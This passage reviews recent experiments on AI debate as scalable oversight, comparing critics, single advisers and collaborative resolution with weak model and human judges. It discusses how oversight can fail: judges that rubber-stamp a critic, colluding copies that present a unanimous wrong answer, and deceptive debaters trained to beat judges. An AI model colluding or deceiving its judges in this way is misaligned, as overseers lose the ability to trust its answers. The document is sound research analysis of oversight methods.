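In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the second debater decide whether to oppose the first. One copy of a strong model solves a problem, and another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. The two copies then exchange two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the problem and the full solution, so the debaters' only possible advantage over it is greater ability.

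Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal began with 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Their later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added over 700 hard mathematics problems.

The researchers scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. If 61 per cent of the solutions are right, a judge who approves all of them is right 61 per cent of the time but scores only 38 out of 100. The table gives the scores when the judge saw the solution alone, the solution with its author's defence, the solution with the critic's opening statement, and the full debate.

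| Task | Strong model, judge | Solution alone | Author's defence | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
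| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as successes for debate, because the full debate clearly beat the author's defence. In mathematics, though, part of that gap arose because the defence made judging worse. The gpt-oss judge scored 74.6 after a full debate but 75.0 when it saw only the solution. Debate beat the solution alone by about five points or more in only four rows.

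On the puzzles and the programming problems where debate worked, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they approved was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than with the author's defence, while they rejected right solutions about as often. For example, a critic could point to an input that made a program fail, or to a grid that didn't fit the proposed rule.

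The two rounds of speeches after the critic's opening added almost nothing. In the successful pairings from the original paper, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them 94 to 99 per cent of the time. If a developer wants only one verdict on each solution, a single written criticism seems to be enough, and it takes much less computation.

### Checking the critic or copying it

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The researchers read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. The judges that benefited from debate had nearly always done so. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67 to 82 per cent of its verdicts on programs without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per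 cent with one.

Both conditions held in the three successful pairings in the original paper, and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether each is necessary. The critic's advantage over the judge might explain the pattern by itself, because a judge that copied the critic would get the critic's score and so improve exactly when the critic was better. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores were within three points of their critics' scores.

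The later post contains some evidence that the judge copies the critic. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it judged correctly, was 88 per cent when the critic was right but 47 per cent when the critic was wrong. For gpt-oss, the figures were 90 and 56 per cent. Copying may not explain the whole difference, because critics are more often wrong on hard problems, which an independent judge would also find harder. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping", although they had told it to check the solution and treat both sides critically. This fits poorly with the high rates of checking in the original paper, possibly because those rates covered only correct verdicts and so left out cases where the judge followed a critic into a mistake.

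Julian Michael objected in a comment on the post that this wasn't adversarial debate and sounded like "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with an assistant. He thought research on supervising AI needs to test the case where the second party is really an opponent.

Suppose 74 per cent of solutions are right, and a critic correctly identifies both right and wrong solutions 85 per cent of the time. If the critic disagrees only when it thinks a solution is wrong, its disagreement raises the chance that the solution is wrong from 26 to about 67 per cent. The judge can then succeed by trusting the critic, even without reading the criticism. If the critic must always disagree, the judge learns nothing from its disagreement alone, so she needs some ability of her own to assess the argument.

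Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debate isn't adversarial. They said they had followed a more cooperative design that Kenton favoured, because it allowed a fairer comparison with an adviser who chooses its own answer. They hope to train models with both kinds of debate. The objection stands, but it limits what the experiment shows about debate more than it undermines the finding that a good critic helps.

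Michael had also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, since judges who say yes and no about equally often tend to score higher on it. The researchers calculated that random verdicts with the same mix of yes and no would have given debate an advantage of only about one point on the programming problems, where the larger Qwen pair had gained 14 points. Ordinary accuracy also rose in all five successful rows, by 11 points on the puzzles with either pair of models but by only 2.5 on mathematics with the larger Qwen pair.

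### Advisers who may change their minds

If the judge will defer to the stronger models anyway, it might be better to have those models settle their dispute first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using a method that borrows from double crux. Two advisers who have given different answers look for a crux, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue for up to five turns or until they agree, and then a weak judge reads the discussion and answers the question.

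The researchers compared this with a debate in which neither adviser could change its answer. They used 620 expert-level questions, mostly in science, and two pairs of advisers: GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were the small models GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| What determined the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 19.6% |
| The judge, after a debate | 49.2% |
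| The judge, after two advisers argued separately | 57.0% |
| The judge, after the advisers tried to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
| The better adviser of each pair, with no judge | 64.6% |

The researchers kept only questions on which exactly one of the two advisers was right at the start of the discussion. Choosing between the two answers at random would therefore have been right 50 per cent of the time, slightly more often than these judges were after a debate. The judges did better when the advisers never replied to each other, so the adversarial exchange seems to have made their decisions worse.

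But the judge had little effect on the result in the collaborative version. The advisers agreed in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the judge then accepted their answer at least 99.5 per cent of the time. The 62.1 per cent therefore mainly measures how often the adviser with the right answer persuaded the other one. In most of the remaining cases, the adviser who started out right must have switched to the wrong answer, and the judge saw two experts agreeing on it.

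The advantage also varied, averaging 21.3 percentage points with GLM and Kimi but only 4.3 with GPT-4o and Claude. On the hardest questions, judges were right 57 or 58 per cent of the time when GPT-4o and Claude argued separately, compared with 38 or 39 per cent otherwise. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than collaboration.

Jiang and colleagues assume that both advisers follow their instructions and reason honestly, and they say that neither method protects the judge from an adviser who doesn't. This assumption matters more for the collaborative method. In a debate, a dishonest adviser faces an opponent who isn't allowed to concede. If advisers may agree, two copies of a system that share a bad aim or a mistaken belief can give the judge a unanimous answer. The test excluded questions that both advisers got wrong from the start.

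### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in these experiments had little reason to prefer one answer. People often do have such a reason, and a skilled debater could exploit it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 34 judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They assessed specific claims from scientific articles, such as whether home-made cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Even a person who firmly believes that masks work may get that question wrong.

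Each judge gave an initial verdict, then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing for opposite sides or one copy arguing for a randomly chosen side. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts in 448 debates and 448 sessions with one adviser.

| Judges | Before and after a debate | Before and after one adviser | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 | 10.1 points |
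| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 | 4.7 points |

Both groups of judges improved by about seven points after debate, although Rahman and colleagues describe it as most helpful to those with mainstream beliefs. Debate's lead over a single adviser was as large as 15.2 points among the mainstream judges because the single adviser misled them. They dropped a correct verdict in 23 per cent of their sessions with one adviser, compared with 9 per cent of their debates. The 4.7-point lead among the sceptics could easily be due to chance. In a version presented at the NeurIPS conference, Rahman and colleagues added claims about climate change and reported an overall lead of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

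*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published by María Victoria Carro and colleagues in October 2026, is the largest recent study with human judges. It divided 507 participants among five arrangements and used much stronger debaters, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debates were about scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners and "mirror life". About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic airliners never existed.

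After one debate, the share of correct verdicts rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser, who was also assigned an answer to defend, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. This is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but the judges had only two answers to choose from, so 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The starting share may also have been low by chance, which would explain some of the rise.

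Carro and colleagues then combined the verdicts of several judges. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Having judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent beforehand and 62.2 per cent afterwards. Similarly, groups of language models in earlier experiments did better by voting than by exchanging answers.

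Language models were less consistent judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after a debate, but that of the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. The researchers also instructed some models to hold the false general belief. Among these, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent after the debates, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5 to 20.2. These models were told both to judge from the assigned point of view and to abandon it if the arguments were strong enough, so their verdicts may show how they resolved conflicting instructions more than how they revise beliefs.

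### Judges who trust the machine

A judge may also be biased because she knows the AI system is usually right. Gabriel Recchia of Modulo Research and his colleagues studied this bias in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026). They gave 106 people 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also got a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

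GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions. The participants were right on 74 per cent without the list and 73 per cent with it, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. Their research made them more confident in its answers even when those answers were wrong.

The participants' explanations suggest how this happened. Several had looked for something that contradicted the answer, found nothing and concluded that it was right. But as with the silence on Temple's forum, finding nothing is good evidence only if a mistake would probably have been found. The participants were amateurs looking into surgery and the law of evidence, and experts judged only 39 per cent of the suggested points likely to lead them towards the right answer.

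Arguments for both sides might have helped. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people talked to an older model, and half of them also read a short argument for each answer. Those who read the arguments were right 73 per cent of the time, and the others 69 per cent. But the model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. Recchia and colleagues didn't test longer debates.

They also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model answered factual questions better than the people or the model could alone. The participants did best when they talked to the model least. That fits a strategy of answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. This strategy wouldn't help them catch a model's mistakes on questions beyond their knowledge.

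Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any such method helped human judges do better than they did with a leading model that gave its own best answer. The studies by Khan, Rahman and Carro don't make this comparison, because their single advisers had to defend the wrong answer about half the time. Human judges clearly do better with two opposed advisers than with a single adviser like that, but developers would more often choose between a debate and an adviser that is usually right.

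### Questions with an answer key

Researchers need to know the right answers to measure a judge's accuracy, so they choose questions that somebody has already settled, such as what happened in a story or whether a program passes its tests. Debate would be most useful on questions that nobody can settle yet, such as whether a plan for an experiment is sound. Elasky and colleagues hope that a critic would expose hidden assumptions in such work, but they used only tasks whose answers a computer could check in their experiments.

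Using questions with known answers causes a further problem when the judges are language models, because the models may have learned the answers in training. Carro and colleagues think this is why several of their judges were right more than 85 per cent of the time before hearing any argument. That leaves little room for debate to improve these judges' accuracy, and debate could also reduce it.

The debaters were rarely much more capable than the judge, either. On the programming problems, the strong models could solve 65 to 74 per cent alone and their judges 52 to 65 per cent. On the puzzles, the main exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 per cent and its judge only 12.5 per cent, yet debate still raised the judge's score by 14 points over the author's defence. This is encouraging, but a judge who couldn't find a puzzle's rule can still test a proposed rule on the example grids, and few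 scientific or political questions come with such a test. Claude Opus 4.5 presumably knew far more than Carro and colleagues' human judges, but those debates were about facts and didn't require anyone to follow a long chain of reasoning.

The debaters had also never learned to beat these judges. Khan and colleagues point out that the models' developers had trained them to be honest, and that debate might work less well with deceptive models. A critic that has practised against one judge for thousands of debates, as Bob did, will have learned tricks that no judge in these experiments had to face.

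None of these experiments used forecasting questions, which would avoid some of these difficulties. Neither the debaters nor the judge can know the answer to a forecasting question during the debate, and everyone can look it up later.
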